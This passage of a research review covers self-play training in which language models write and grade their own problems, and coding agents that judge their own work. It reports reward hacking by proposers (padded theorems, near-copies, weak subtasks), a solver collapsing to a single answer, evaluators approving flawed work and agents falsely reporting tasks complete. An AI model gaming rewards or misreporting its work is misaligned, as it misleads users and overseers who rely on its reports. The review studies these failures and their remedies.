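The proposer's reward doesn't reflect this mistake because it depends only on how much the answers agree. Suppose a solver always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer, and it answers nine times, so there can't be a tie. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right. At 60%, the majority is right about 73% of the time, and at 40%, only about 27%. But the votes are split just as evenly at 40% as at 60%, on average, so the proposer gets the same expected reward. R-Zero's expected reward is highest at 50%, where the majority label is wrong half the time.

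Labels are more reliable when the wrong answers are scattered. If four of eight answers are 41 and the other four are all different, 41 is probably right. Slips in a long multiplication can produce many different wrong numbers, whereas a mistaken rule tends to produce the same one each time.

The solver's answers can also disagree because a problem's wording is ambiguous. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that R-Zero's score measures only how confused the solver is. The filter removes problems with very little agreement, which have some of the worst labels. But it also removes problems on which eight or more of the ten answers agree, where the vote is usually most reliable.

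Huang and colleagues tracked the accuracy of the labels by sampling 200 problems after each of the first three rounds and treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. They made a second estimate with Google's Gemini. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same loop for questions about images and checked the labels with another model, ChatGLM-Flash.

| Labels and annotator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
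|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | not reported |
| R-Zero, Gemini | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |
| VisPlay, ChatGLM-Flash | 72% | 65% | 61% | not reported |

R-Zero's solver improved over these three rounds, from 48% accuracy on the first round's problems before training to 61% afterward. But the problems also became harder. The solver from the end of the first round correctly answered 59% of the first round's problems and only 47% of the third round's. The labels seem to have got worse because the problems' difficulty increased faster than the solver improved.

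All three estimates rely on a model to supply the right answers. If that model makes more mistakes on harder problems, those mistakes account for some of the apparent fall. The two R-Zero estimates differ by up to 14 points, so the trend is more certain than the exact figures.

In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) had human raters check the majority-vote labels for 500 generated questions about images, and found that 24% of the labels were wrong. In one example, a picture shows one mug, but three of the solver's five answers were "two".

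### Gains followed by a decline

R-Zero improved its solver even though many labels were wrong. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds. These tests have known answers, so the scores do not depend on the majority vote. A solver that practised on problems from an untrained proposer reached 45.0, which suggests that choosing problems by difficulty helped. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, the score on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

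Within 20 training steps, Chen and colleagues' proposer moved from sums such as 563 + 247 − 189 to expressions with division and powers. Their solver's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. A version trained with a reward for the format of the answer reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations, so learning the expected format could account for much of the gain on equations.

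The evidence for VisPlay is mixed. He et al. report that a small model's average score on image tests rose from 30.6 to 47.3. But when Heakl et al. applied VisPlay to three newer models and tested them on a different set of benchmarks, the average changed by between −0.2 and +0.3 points. The method may help less with models that already do well.

R-Zero's gains also did not last. The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell to 46.5 in the fourth round, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model was at its best after one round. Huang and colleagues argue that wrong labels were not the main cause, because the smaller model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the larger one was still at its best with 49%. This rules out a single threshold of label accuracy for all models, but a smaller model may tolerate fewer wrong labels. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on self-written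 data may also reduce the variety of a model's output or strengthen its existing biases.

R-Zero became less stable when one model acted as both proposer and solver. By the Gemini estimate, 63% of the shared model's first-round labels were right, compared with 71% for separate models. By the third round, the figures had fallen to 33% and 49%. The shared model's test score peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it has written.

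### When the vote is the only reward

In R-Zero, the problems and the labels change together, so it is hard to tell which causes the decline. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested majority-vote labels separately. They gave the model existing competition problems without the answers, instead of having it write its own, and called the method self-rewarded training.

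At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer to that problem and 0 otherwise. The most common answer came from the current version of the model, so it could change during training. Shafayat and colleagues compared this method with the same training using true answers. They used three sets of training problems and tested the model on other competitions.

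On two of the three sets, the model did about as well as one trained on true answers, and its test score roughly doubled. On the third and largest set, DAPO, it improved just as quickly at first. Its score peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the final score from training on true answers, and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving gradually. The score also collapsed on one of the other sets when training went through the problems more than twice.

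The model's reward from its own votes jumped just as its test accuracy fell. By then it was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

A model can maximize this reward by giving the same answer to every problem. If it always answers 0, all 32 answers to each problem match, so the average reward is 1, the highest possible. A model that tries to solve the problems and agrees with its own majority 80% of the time averages only 0.8. A perfect solver would also average 1, but always answering 0 is much easier to learn. Once all the answers to a problem match, none gets a higher reward than the average for that problem, so the vote no longer gives a signal to change the model.

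R-Zero has some protection against this collapse. If the solver always answered 0, all ten of its answers to each problem would match, so the filter would reject every problem and the proposer would earn no reward. But the filter doesn't prevent the solver from learning wrong answers to problems it still answers inconsistently, such as the one about multiples of 3 and 5.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. This preserves the gains, but it brings back an external check.

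### Why wrong labels can cancel out

The early success in these experiments is surprising, because a vote can only return an answer that the model already favours. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains it by looking at a whole batch of problems instead of one at a time. The paper uses existing problems, not ones written by the model.

Each training step combines many problems' updates to the same parameters. In a batch of typical size, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many other wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

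Errors that push in unrelated directions largely cancel out. In a batch of *B* problems, their combined effect is proportional to √*B*, while the useful signal the problems share is proportional to *B*. Going from 100 problems to 400 therefore doubles the effect of the errors but quadruples the signal. If the errors share a direction, their effect also grows in proportion to *B*, so a larger batch doesn't reduce it relative to the signal.

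Random mistakes show how this works. Suppose a faulty checker reverses each true reward *r*, which is 0 or 1, with probability *ε*. The expected reward is then:

(1 − *ε*)*r* + *ε*(1 − *r*) = (1 − 2*ε*)*r* + *ε*

The added *ε* is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the training method subtracts the average, leaving the true signal multiplied by 1 − 2*ε*. If the checker reverses 20% of rewards, the expected update is 60% of its normal size but still points in the right direction.

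Wilson and colleagues tested this by calculating the update that each reward would produce from the same set of answers. The table shows their results for one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A value of 1 means the expected update points in the same direction as the update from training on true answers, 0 means the two are unrelated, and a negative value means the expected update points away from it. The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

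| Reward | Answers given the wrong reward | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True rewards, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True rewards, some reversed according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True rewards, more reversed according to answer length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Reversing a fifth of the rewards at random did not change the direction, but reversing the same share by a single rule, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, changed it greatly. The majority vote's errors behaved like random errors on all five models that Wilson and colleagues examined.

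A model can therefore improve on a problem that has the wrong label. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still raised the model's chance of answering correctly on 82% of them. The effect also carried over to test problems. Of 66 hard problems on which the majority was wrong before training, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, while 3 of the 68 on which it was right became wrong.

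The labels have to come from the current model. Labels from the untrained model were almost as accurate but produced only 63% of the useful update, compared with 98% for labels from the current model.

Training on true answers still gave better results. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's majority answer on 500 test problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with true answers. Even if the two kinds of training agree closely at each step, small differences can add up. Over nine steps, the errors from the vote built up slightly faster than they would have if the errors at different steps were unrelated.

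### When each result holds

The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues found is compatible with this explanation. If a model starts to give the same answer to every problem, its errors are no longer unrelated, and they all push it towards that answer. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps and did not analyse the sharp rise in the randomness of the model's output after step 15, so their result does not cover long training.

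Batch size may also explain part of the difference. Wilson and colleagues used 256 problems per step and estimated that the shared signal becomes stronger than the problem-specific noise once a batch reaches 37 to 66 problems, depending on the model. Shafayat and colleagues used 16, which may have left more noise in each update.

The model's earlier training also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen models, which had been trained on a lot of mathematics and science, with Llama models, which had less preparation in those subjects. Here too, the researchers supplied the problems. The Qwen models learned skills in both subjects that carried over to new problems, even when the reward came from their own outputs. The Llama models quickly reached high training rewards, but their gains carried over poorly. One Llama model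 did much better after extra training on mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning.

Majority-vote labels are a reasonable substitute for true ones in short training runs if the model already knows the subject, the problems are varied and the batches are large. They become risky when training is long, repeats the same problems or covers a subject where the model has a consistent misconception.

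A task proposer can make these conditions harder to meet. If the solver's answers are split between subtracting an overlap once and subtracting it twice, the proposer can earn a high reward by writing many such problems. The wrong labels would then all push the solver toward the same mistake. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it may not penalize a question about multiples of 3 and 5 and another about students of French and German, even though both invite that mistake.

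### Attempts to stabilise the loop

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R-Zero's problems became much less varied in the first 50 training steps and then much longer. The longer problems were harder for the solver but did not require deeper reasoning. Yu and colleagues regard this as reward hacking by the proposer, because it made problems more difficult without making them more useful.

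R-Few adds a small amount of human data. The proposer sees up to five human examples when it writes a problem, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and self-written problems. With R-Few, the length and variety of the problems stayed stable. The table shows average scores on nine mathematics and general reasoning tests for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
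| None | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human dataset | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of the human dataset | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with the whole human dataset | 56.0 |

The full dataset has 232,000 examples, so 5% is still more than 11,000. A smaller model also improved with R-Few, but its score of 50.7 remained well behind General-Reasoner's 54.3. The human data gave the proposer better examples to follow and the solver some reliable answers, but the comparison doesn't separate these two benefits.

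Other systems change how they choose problems or judge answers. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes a proposer that earns an extra reward when several versions of the solver disagree. This can expose a mistake that only one version makes, but not one they all share. *J-Zero* (2026) replaces the vote with scores from a judge model. The system can then assess answers that don't match word for word, but it depends on the judge's accuracy.

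Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero is hard to apply to creative writing or conversation, which have no single correct answer to vote for. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to this kind of open-ended text.

Heakl and colleagues dropped the vote. Their model describes an image as a structured record, such as a table of the values in a chart, and fixed programs use the record to write a question and calculate the answer. The model can still misread the image, so it checks each fact in the record that the answer depends on. Human raters judged 94% of the resulting answers correct, compared with 76% of the majority-vote labels.

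## Models that write their own problems and face an external checker

A majority vote can reward a wrong answer because the label comes from the solver's own answers. Some systems still have the model write its own problems, but leave the grading to a program that the model cannot influence.

### Python supplies the answer

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one language model to both propose and solve problems made from short Python programs. As proposer, the model writes a program and an input for it. Python then runs the program and records the output, so the right answer never comes from the model.

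In one problem, the program takes a list and a number *k* and returns the length of the longest unbroken stretch of the list with at most *k* different values. For the list 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and *k* = 2, the longest stretch is 1, 2, 1, 2, so Python returns 4. The system checks that the program runs without an error, gives the same output twice and uses no forbidden modules, such as those for random numbers or the current time.

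The solver reads the program and the input and has to predict the output without running anything. Suppose it answers eight times, with six 3s and two 4s. A majority vote would make 3 the label, but here only the 4s earn a reward. If *s* is the share of correct answers, the proposer's reward is:

*r* = 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and 0 otherwise

The proposer gets a reward of 0.75 for this problem. The reward is highest when only one of the eight answers is right, whereas R-Zero's is highest when half the answers agree.

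Predicting the output is one of three kinds of task.

| Task | What the solver receives | What it must supply | How Python checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program and an input | The output | Compares it with the recorded output |
| Abduction | A program and an output | An input that produces it | Runs the program on that input |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a description | A program | Runs it on those inputs and on hidden ones |

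An abduction task can have many right answers. In the example, a list of four 5s with *k* = 1 also gives 4, and Python would accept it even though the proposer used a different input.

Training on its own problems raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on human-written tests of programming and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, improved only from 16.0 to 19.2, and scored 20.5 when trained on human-written problems instead.

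Rewarding the proposer for difficulty contributed little to these gains. In a test with a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 46.8, and a version that trained only the solver scored 45.4. The score fell further, to 43.8, when the proposer was no longer shown earlier problems or told to write something different. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with a coding model. The difficulty reward raised the average on programming tests from 55.0 to 56.9 but left mathematics almost unchanged, at 47.7 with the reward and 48.0 without it. The version without the reward was run only once, so small differences mean little.

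### Valid problems that teach nothing

Python cannot mark answers to these problems wrongly, because the program defines the right answer. Even a program with a bug makes a puzzle with an exact answer, though the puzzle may not be worth solving.

In one published example, the proposer tried to write a problem that needed "deep algorithmic reasoning" to rebuild a grid from a jumbled list. But the program it wrote uses only the length of the list. Any list of twenty items produces the recorded output, so a solver asked for a matching input could answer with twenty zeros.

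The proposer earns nothing if the long comments and pointless loops never mislead the solver, but it earns a high reward if they usually do. The reward depends on how often the solver fails, and a confusing problem can cause as many failures as a deep one.

### A proof that covers every input

Wilf and colleagues had the task proposer write specifications instead of programs. A specification states which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the result. The solver writes a program in Rust, and the formal verifier Verus looks for a proof that the program meets the specification.

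A specification for finding the largest number in a list goes through these steps:

1. The proposer writes three conditions. The list has at least one number, no number in it is greater than the result, and the result is itself in the list.
2. Verus checks that the specification is well formed, before any program exists. Only 47.7% of the proposer's distinct specifications passed this check on average.
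3. The solver makes ten attempts. A good one reads through the list, keeping the largest number so far. It also includes a hint for the proof, which is that the conditions hold at each step for the part already read.
4. Verus accepts an attempt if it can prove all the conditions.
5. The system labels the problem by how many attempts passed, from easy (at least 80%) to impossible (none). It trains the solver on one accepted program for each solved problem, then shows the proposer a sample of labelled problems and asks for new ones at each level.

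Two design choices make this loop harder to game. The proposer learns only from the examples in its prompt, so training doesn't push it towards a high score. The solver trains only on accepted programs and isn't penalised for rejected ones, because some of those are correct.

Wilf and colleagues started with 274 specifications derived from human-written problems and used a small model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows how often a single attempt passed on two other sets of human-written problems.

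| Training | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting problems only | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Full method | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Full method, but training on unverified programs too | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Full method without difficulty labels | 23.0% | 13.8% |
| Full method with the same examples in every prompt | 20.3% | 14.3% |

Without verification, the self-written problems barely improved results on MBPP and worsened them on HumanEval. The difficulty labels mattered much less than verification, partly because they only loosely controlled how hard the problems were. The solver passed 55% of its attempts at problems the proposer meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

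The specification may be too weak. If the proposer leaves out the condition that the result must be in the list, a program that always returns the largest number the computer can store meets the specification, and Verus would correctly accept it. If the conditions on the input contradict each other, no input is allowed and every program passes. The check in step 2 would miss both mistakes because it examines only the form of the specification. The gains on human-written problems show that many of the specifications were useful, but not how many were trivial.

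Self-written unit tests leave more room for wrong programs to pass, because they check only particular inputs. Wilf and colleagues give the example of a program meant to recognise prime numbers, where the only test is that 3 is prime. A program that returns true for 3 and false for everything else passes. The programming version of Self-Questioning Language Models runs this risk.

### Theorems full of "or"

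Poor problems are a bigger concern in long training runs, because the proposer has time to learn what earns a reward. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this with theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They aimed to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323. For each one still unproved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem for the solver to practise on.

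At first, the proposer's reward depended only on how difficult its theorems were. A theorem scored nothing if all eight proof attempts failed or if it was among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it scored 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded.

Over time, the proposer's theorems became long and convoluted. More than 80% came to have conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. The solver needs to prove only one of the alternatives, but it has to find one it can prove. Adding alternatives can therefore make it fail more often without requiring any new mathematics. This was reward hacking by the proposer, even though Lean accepted only valid proofs throughout.

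Bailey and colleagues countered it with a third role, the Guide, which scores each new theorem. The Guide is a copy of the original model and does not change during training. It rates how relevant the theorem is to its target (0 to 5), how complicated the conclusion is (0 to 4), and whether any assumptions are unnecessary (0 or 1). The score is:

*G* = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

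If complexity is 3 or 4, *G* is 0 however relevant the theorem is. A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary assumptions has a *G* of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The proposer's reward is *G* multiplied by the difficulty reward, so a theorem has to score well on both.

With the Guide, the theorems stayed close to the targets in length and form. For one target about the sides of a triangle, the guided proposer wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is one of the cases a full proof has to cover. Without the Guide, the proposer wrote a convoluted set of alternatives for the same target.

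The Guide had a smaller effect on the number of theorems solved. From curves fitted to the results, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually solve 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, and this difference of 1.6 points is only slightly above that threshold. But the guided version was ahead throughout training, even though the unguided proposer produced more theorems that the solver could learn from.

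Tying each problem to an unsolved target mattered more. When the proposer wrote theorems without seeing a target or receiving a Guide score, the solver did no better than with ordinary training on the targets alone. Freezing the proposer kept its theorems from degenerating, but the solver soon mastered them. It solved fewer targets with the frozen proposer than with the unguided one, so a proposer that drifts can still be more useful than one that never changes.

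The Guide brings back a form of self-verification, because a copy of the model now judges the quality of the problems. Its rubric also contains human judgment, since Bailey and colleagues found flaws in generated theorems and revised the prompt to penalise them. But a mistake by the Guide does less damage than a mistake by a judge of solutions, because it can waste practice on a poor theorem but cannot make Lean accept a false proof.

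*CompassPlay* describes another way to reward useful problems. The proposer earns a reward when training on its problem would change the solver's parameters in a similar direction to training on a reference problem. In the programming experiments, where the proposer never saw the reference problems, this method beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on programming tests and 2.7 on mathematics.

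In Lean, the reference was the theorem in the proposer's prompt, and the easiest way to match a theorem is to copy it. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, many identical except for variable names. Adding another factor that reduced the reward for similar wording suppressed the copying.

### Explorer-Zero saves the result as the test

Programs and theorems are self-contained, but many agents have to act in an environment that changes as they work. A task proposer that sees only the starting state may lack the information to tell which tasks are possible. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the proposer act first and describe the task afterwards, as LMA3's relabeller does. The system saves the state the proposer reached and resets the environment, and the solver must then reach the same state using only the description.

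One task came from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The proposer logged in to a music app, looked through the user's liked songs, created a playlist and added four songs. It then wrote an instruction to create a playlist with that title and those songs. The solver succeeds if its changes to the app match the saved state, which contains the finished playlist.

The proposer can also mark subtasks, and the system saves the state at each one. A solver that fails the whole task earns a reward equal to the share of these saved states it reached. This helps the solver learn from hard tasks. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, there is an 85% chance that all 16 attempts in a training batch fail. Without partial credit, those attempts would all score zero, and the solver would learn nothing from them.

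The proposer decides when to save a state, the simulator records it, and the researchers' fixed rules compare it with the solver's state, so no model or person writes a test program for each task. The rules ignore some differences, such as which of two apples the agent moved in a simulated kitchen. A filter then rejects a task if the proposer never submitted a final description, if two subtasks repeat each other, or if the description names an app or object that the proposer did not use.

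The filter doesn't check whether a description matches its saved state. In the playlist example, the proposer marked a subtask as creating the playlist and adding relevant songs before it had added any, so the saved state was an empty playlist. It also marked logging in as a subtask, although its prompt prohibited this, and the filter accepted it. Under the reward rule, a solver that matched all three subtasks and then stopped would earn the full reward of 1 without adding any songs.

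The proposer has an incentive to add weak subtasks, because each one earns a reward of 0.3, while a task of ideal difficulty earns 1. Even so, weak subtasks do not seem to have become dominant. Liu and colleagues traced which of the proposer's steps contributed to the final result, and found that the share of contributing steps was larger when the proposer was rewarded for subtasks than when it was not.

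The check is therefore external only in that the solver cannot alter the saved state or the comparison, so it cannot earn a reward just by claiming success. The proposer, which is part of the same system, chooses the state and writes the sentence meant to describe it, and nothing outside the system confirms that the two agree. Absolute Zero and the Verus system avoid this problem because the solver works directly from the program or specification that the checker uses.

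The final scores come from the benchmarks' own tests, so they do not depend on the saved states. The table gives success rates for a 30-billion-parameter model on AppWorld and a 4-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple experiments.

| Training tasks and check | AppWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.2% | 7.0% |
| Proposer doesn't act first; most common final state counts as correct | 29.5% | 4.8% |
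| Proposer acts first; most common final state counts as correct | 47.3% | 24.8% |
| Proposer acts first; its own final state counts as correct | 45.8% | 24.7% |
| The same, with subtasks | 59.7% | 42.9% |
| Human-written tasks | 62.7% | 49.6% |

On these two benchmarks, replacing a majority vote with the saved final state made almost no difference. The large gains came from having the proposer act first and from adding subtasks, which the saved states made possible. On a third benchmark, with household tasks, the saved state seems to have mattered much more. The success rate was 65.7% with the saved state and 24.3% with the vote, but Liu and colleagues tested the two versions on different sets of tasks. Adding subtasks also changed both the tasks and the solver's reward, so it is unclear which change helped.

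### Which tasks have a checker

These methods work when a program can check whether the solver succeeded. Calculations, proofs and code with a full specification meet this condition. So do many tasks in games and simulated apps, if the system can record the state and return to the same starting point for every attempt. Liu and colleagues note that the live web doesn't allow such resets. A website may change between two attempts, and an agent cannot take back an email it has sent.

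Comparing states also requires a task with a definite end state, such as making a playlist of four named songs. Writing a good cover letter has no single correct result, so if the proposer saved its own letter as the test, the system would reject every other letter, including better ones.

Even in mathematics, someone has to translate the problem into a form the checker can read. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 theorems that software had translated from ordinary mathematics into Lean. They removed about a third because another model, GPT-5 mini, judged them impossible to prove. Lean can check a proof of the translated theorem but not whether the translation means the same as the original.

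For tasks without such a checker, Bailey and colleagues suggest using models as judges. A robot might practise in a world simulated by one model while another model judged whether it had reached its goal. They point out that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their own answers imperfectly, so a perfect checker may not be necessary. But the judge could still mark unfinished tasks as complete, as happens in Voyager and PAE.

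Everyday programming falls between these cases. Tests can check part of what a user wants, but few users write a full specification, and a coding agent can often write or edit the tests itself.

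## Coding agents that declare their own work finished

A person who wants a new application may describe it to a coding agent in only a sentence or two. The agent then has to work out which features the application needs, choose which to build first and decide when each one works. It therefore sets most of the tasks within the person's goal and often judges whether it has completed them.

In an example from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), an agent expanded a request to copy claude.ai, the company's chat website, into a list of more than 200 features. Anthropic redesigned the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools, runs its commands and starts new sessions, to deal with two mistakes its agents kept making on such projects.

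### A list on which everything starts as failing

A large project doesn't fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The agent has to work in separate sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 this way, the model tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context with a feature half built. Later in a project, the model would start a new session, see that much of the work existed, and declare the job done.

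The second mistake is like that of the agent that reported full coverage after finding 15.9% of an archive. Both agents could see what they had but had no record of what was missing. Anthropic's remedy was to create that record in the first session, which turns the request into a list of features. Each feature has steps for testing it and a field for whether it passes, initially set to failing. For a button that starts a new chat, the agent has to click the button and check that a new conversation opens and appears in the sidebar.

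Each later session follows a routine that two Anthropic engineers, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), describe in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*:

1. Read the notes that earlier sessions left.
2. Start the application and check that its basic functions still work.
3. Choose one feature that does not pass yet.
4. Build it and test it.
5. If it works, save the code and mark the feature as passing.

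This is self-verification, because the session that builds a feature also decides whether to mark it complete. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a software company's summary of Anthropic's work, Claude marked features as complete after running unit tests or sending a request directly to the server, and often failed to notice that the feature didn't work for someone using the website. A wrong mark has the same effect as a false entry on Voyager's list of completed tasks, because later sessions skip the feature and choose one still marked as failing.

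Anthropic then told Claude to test every feature in a browser, using a tool that clicks, types and takes screenshots. This exposed bugs Claude had missed when reading the code. But the tool could not show the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them remained buggier than the rest.

The instructions also prohibited removing or editing tests, but the agent could still mark any failing entry as passing. ZenML points out that Anthropic published no completion rates or bug counts, so it is unclear how much these changes helped.

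### A second agent that uses the application

In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran reports that agents assessing their own work praised it confidently even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test gives a clear yes or no.

Rajasekaran split the work among three agents. A planner expands the request into a specification, a builder writes the code, and an evaluator judges it. The planner describes what the application should do but leaves out most technical details, because a mistake in those would spread to everything built on them. The first version of this harness divided a project into stages, called sprints, and handled each one as follows:

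1. The builder proposes what it will build and how to check that it works.
2. The evaluator objects if the plan is too large, the tests are weak or unusual cases are missing.
3. The two agents exchange files until they agree on the acceptance criteria.
4. The builder writes the code.
5. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser, tries the features, and checks the server and the database.
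6. The evaluator scores the work. If any score is below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the builder receives a list of faults to repair.

Agreeing on the criteria first makes it harder for the evaluator to adjust its standard to suit the finished work. The Universal Verifier avoids this problem in the same way.

In a test with Claude Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games. The level editor alone had 27 criteria. One required a tool that fills a rectangle with tiles when the user drags the mouse across it. The code contained a function for this, but the tool placed tiles only at the two ends of the drag when the evaluator tried it. Another bug made the server treat the word "reorder" in a web address as the number of an animation frame and return an error. Prabaker and Wilson report that the code had passed its unit tests despite this bug.

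At first, the evaluator found real problems, decided they weren't serious, and approved the work anyway. It also tested only the obvious cases. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that differed from his own and rewrote its prompt over several rounds. The evaluator is still another copy of the builder's model, so the system still verifies itself, but it gets its evidence from the running application, and a person has adjusted its standards.

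Those adjustments had side effects in a separate experiment on web design, where the builder revised a page 5 to 15 times in response to the evaluator's scores. The scores generally rose, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run to the last one. A phrase about "museum quality" in the criteria also made the designs look more alike, because the builder was responding to the wording of the criteria as well as to the quality they were meant to describe.

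### What the evaluator cost

Rajasekaran gave the same request for a game maker to a single agent and to the three-agent harness.

| | One agent | Planner, builder and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Playing a game | Characters appeared but did not respond to the keys | The character moved, with some faults in the physics |

The single agent's program looked plausible, but problems appeared when someone tried to play a game. The three-agent version was clearly better, but it also had a longer specification and more than twenty times the budget. Each version was run only once, and the person who designed the harness judged the results, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

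A later run shows the evaluator's contribution more clearly. In it, Rajasekaran used Opus 4.6 and asked for a music production program that runs in a browser.

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 9 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 7 minutes | $3.09 |
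| Third build | 11 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 10 minutes | $4.06 |

The three evaluations cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. The repairs that followed from them cost another $42.77. If the agent had stopped after the first build, the bill would have been about $72 instead of $125, but the user would not have been able to move recorded clips along the timeline. The second evaluation found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

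The evaluator could operate the program's controls but could not hear the music. Prabaker and Wilson report that listeners thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

People can also be too quick to accept an agent's work. A researcher at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had Opus 4.6 recreate two card games in text form. After about two hours with each, the researcher judged both mostly playable. Months later, a closer look at one game revealed more problems, which only an experienced player or a careful examination would be likely to find. The researcher's impression was that models' work often looks good at first but worse on inspection, whereas first impressions of human work are more reliable.

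### What changed with newer models

Some of these remedies soon became unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work early when it neared the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's harness cleared the window and started a fresh session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Opus 4.5 did not do this, which made the resets "dead weight".

With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the evaluator to the end of each build. The model could now do many tasks reliably without an evaluator, so checking them only added overhead, but the evaluator still helped with work at the limit of the model's ability. He kept the planner too, because without it the builder started coding at once and produced an application with fewer features.

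A better model therefore still needs a judge if people then give it harder work. When the solver fails more often, a larger share of the work that the same judge passes is bad, as the arithmetic in the first section showed.

### False success in AppWorld and customer service

Anthropic's posts describe the problem but don't measure how often it occurs. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted cases of "false success", in which an agent judging its own work reports that a task is complete but a program that checks the environment finds that it isn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of one.

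People wrote the tasks in both of Advani's datasets, so the results concern how agents judge their work, not how they choose it. One dataset has 9,876 attempts by eight models at simulated customer service tasks from a test called tau2-bench. The other comes from AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps described earlier. AppWorld agents can end an attempt by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, which makes their verdict easy to compare with the true result.

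| Dataset | Failures examined | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |

The three-quarters figure for AppWorld is a share of failed attempts, not of all attempts. It covers only those in which the agent recorded a verdict, and only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure. Advani left out two other designs because they recorded success whenever they finished. The AppWorld agents used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o. In tau2-bench, where most attempts succeeded, false successes made up about 6% of all attempts.

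Newer models differed widely. In tau2-bench, GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of the tasks it failed, compared with 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, but it used this reasoning to argue that an action must have worked instead of checking the database.

The rate in telecom may be low because the simulated customer can check the state of the phone independently. But telecom is the only area of the test where the customer can do this, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

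### How well models spot a false success

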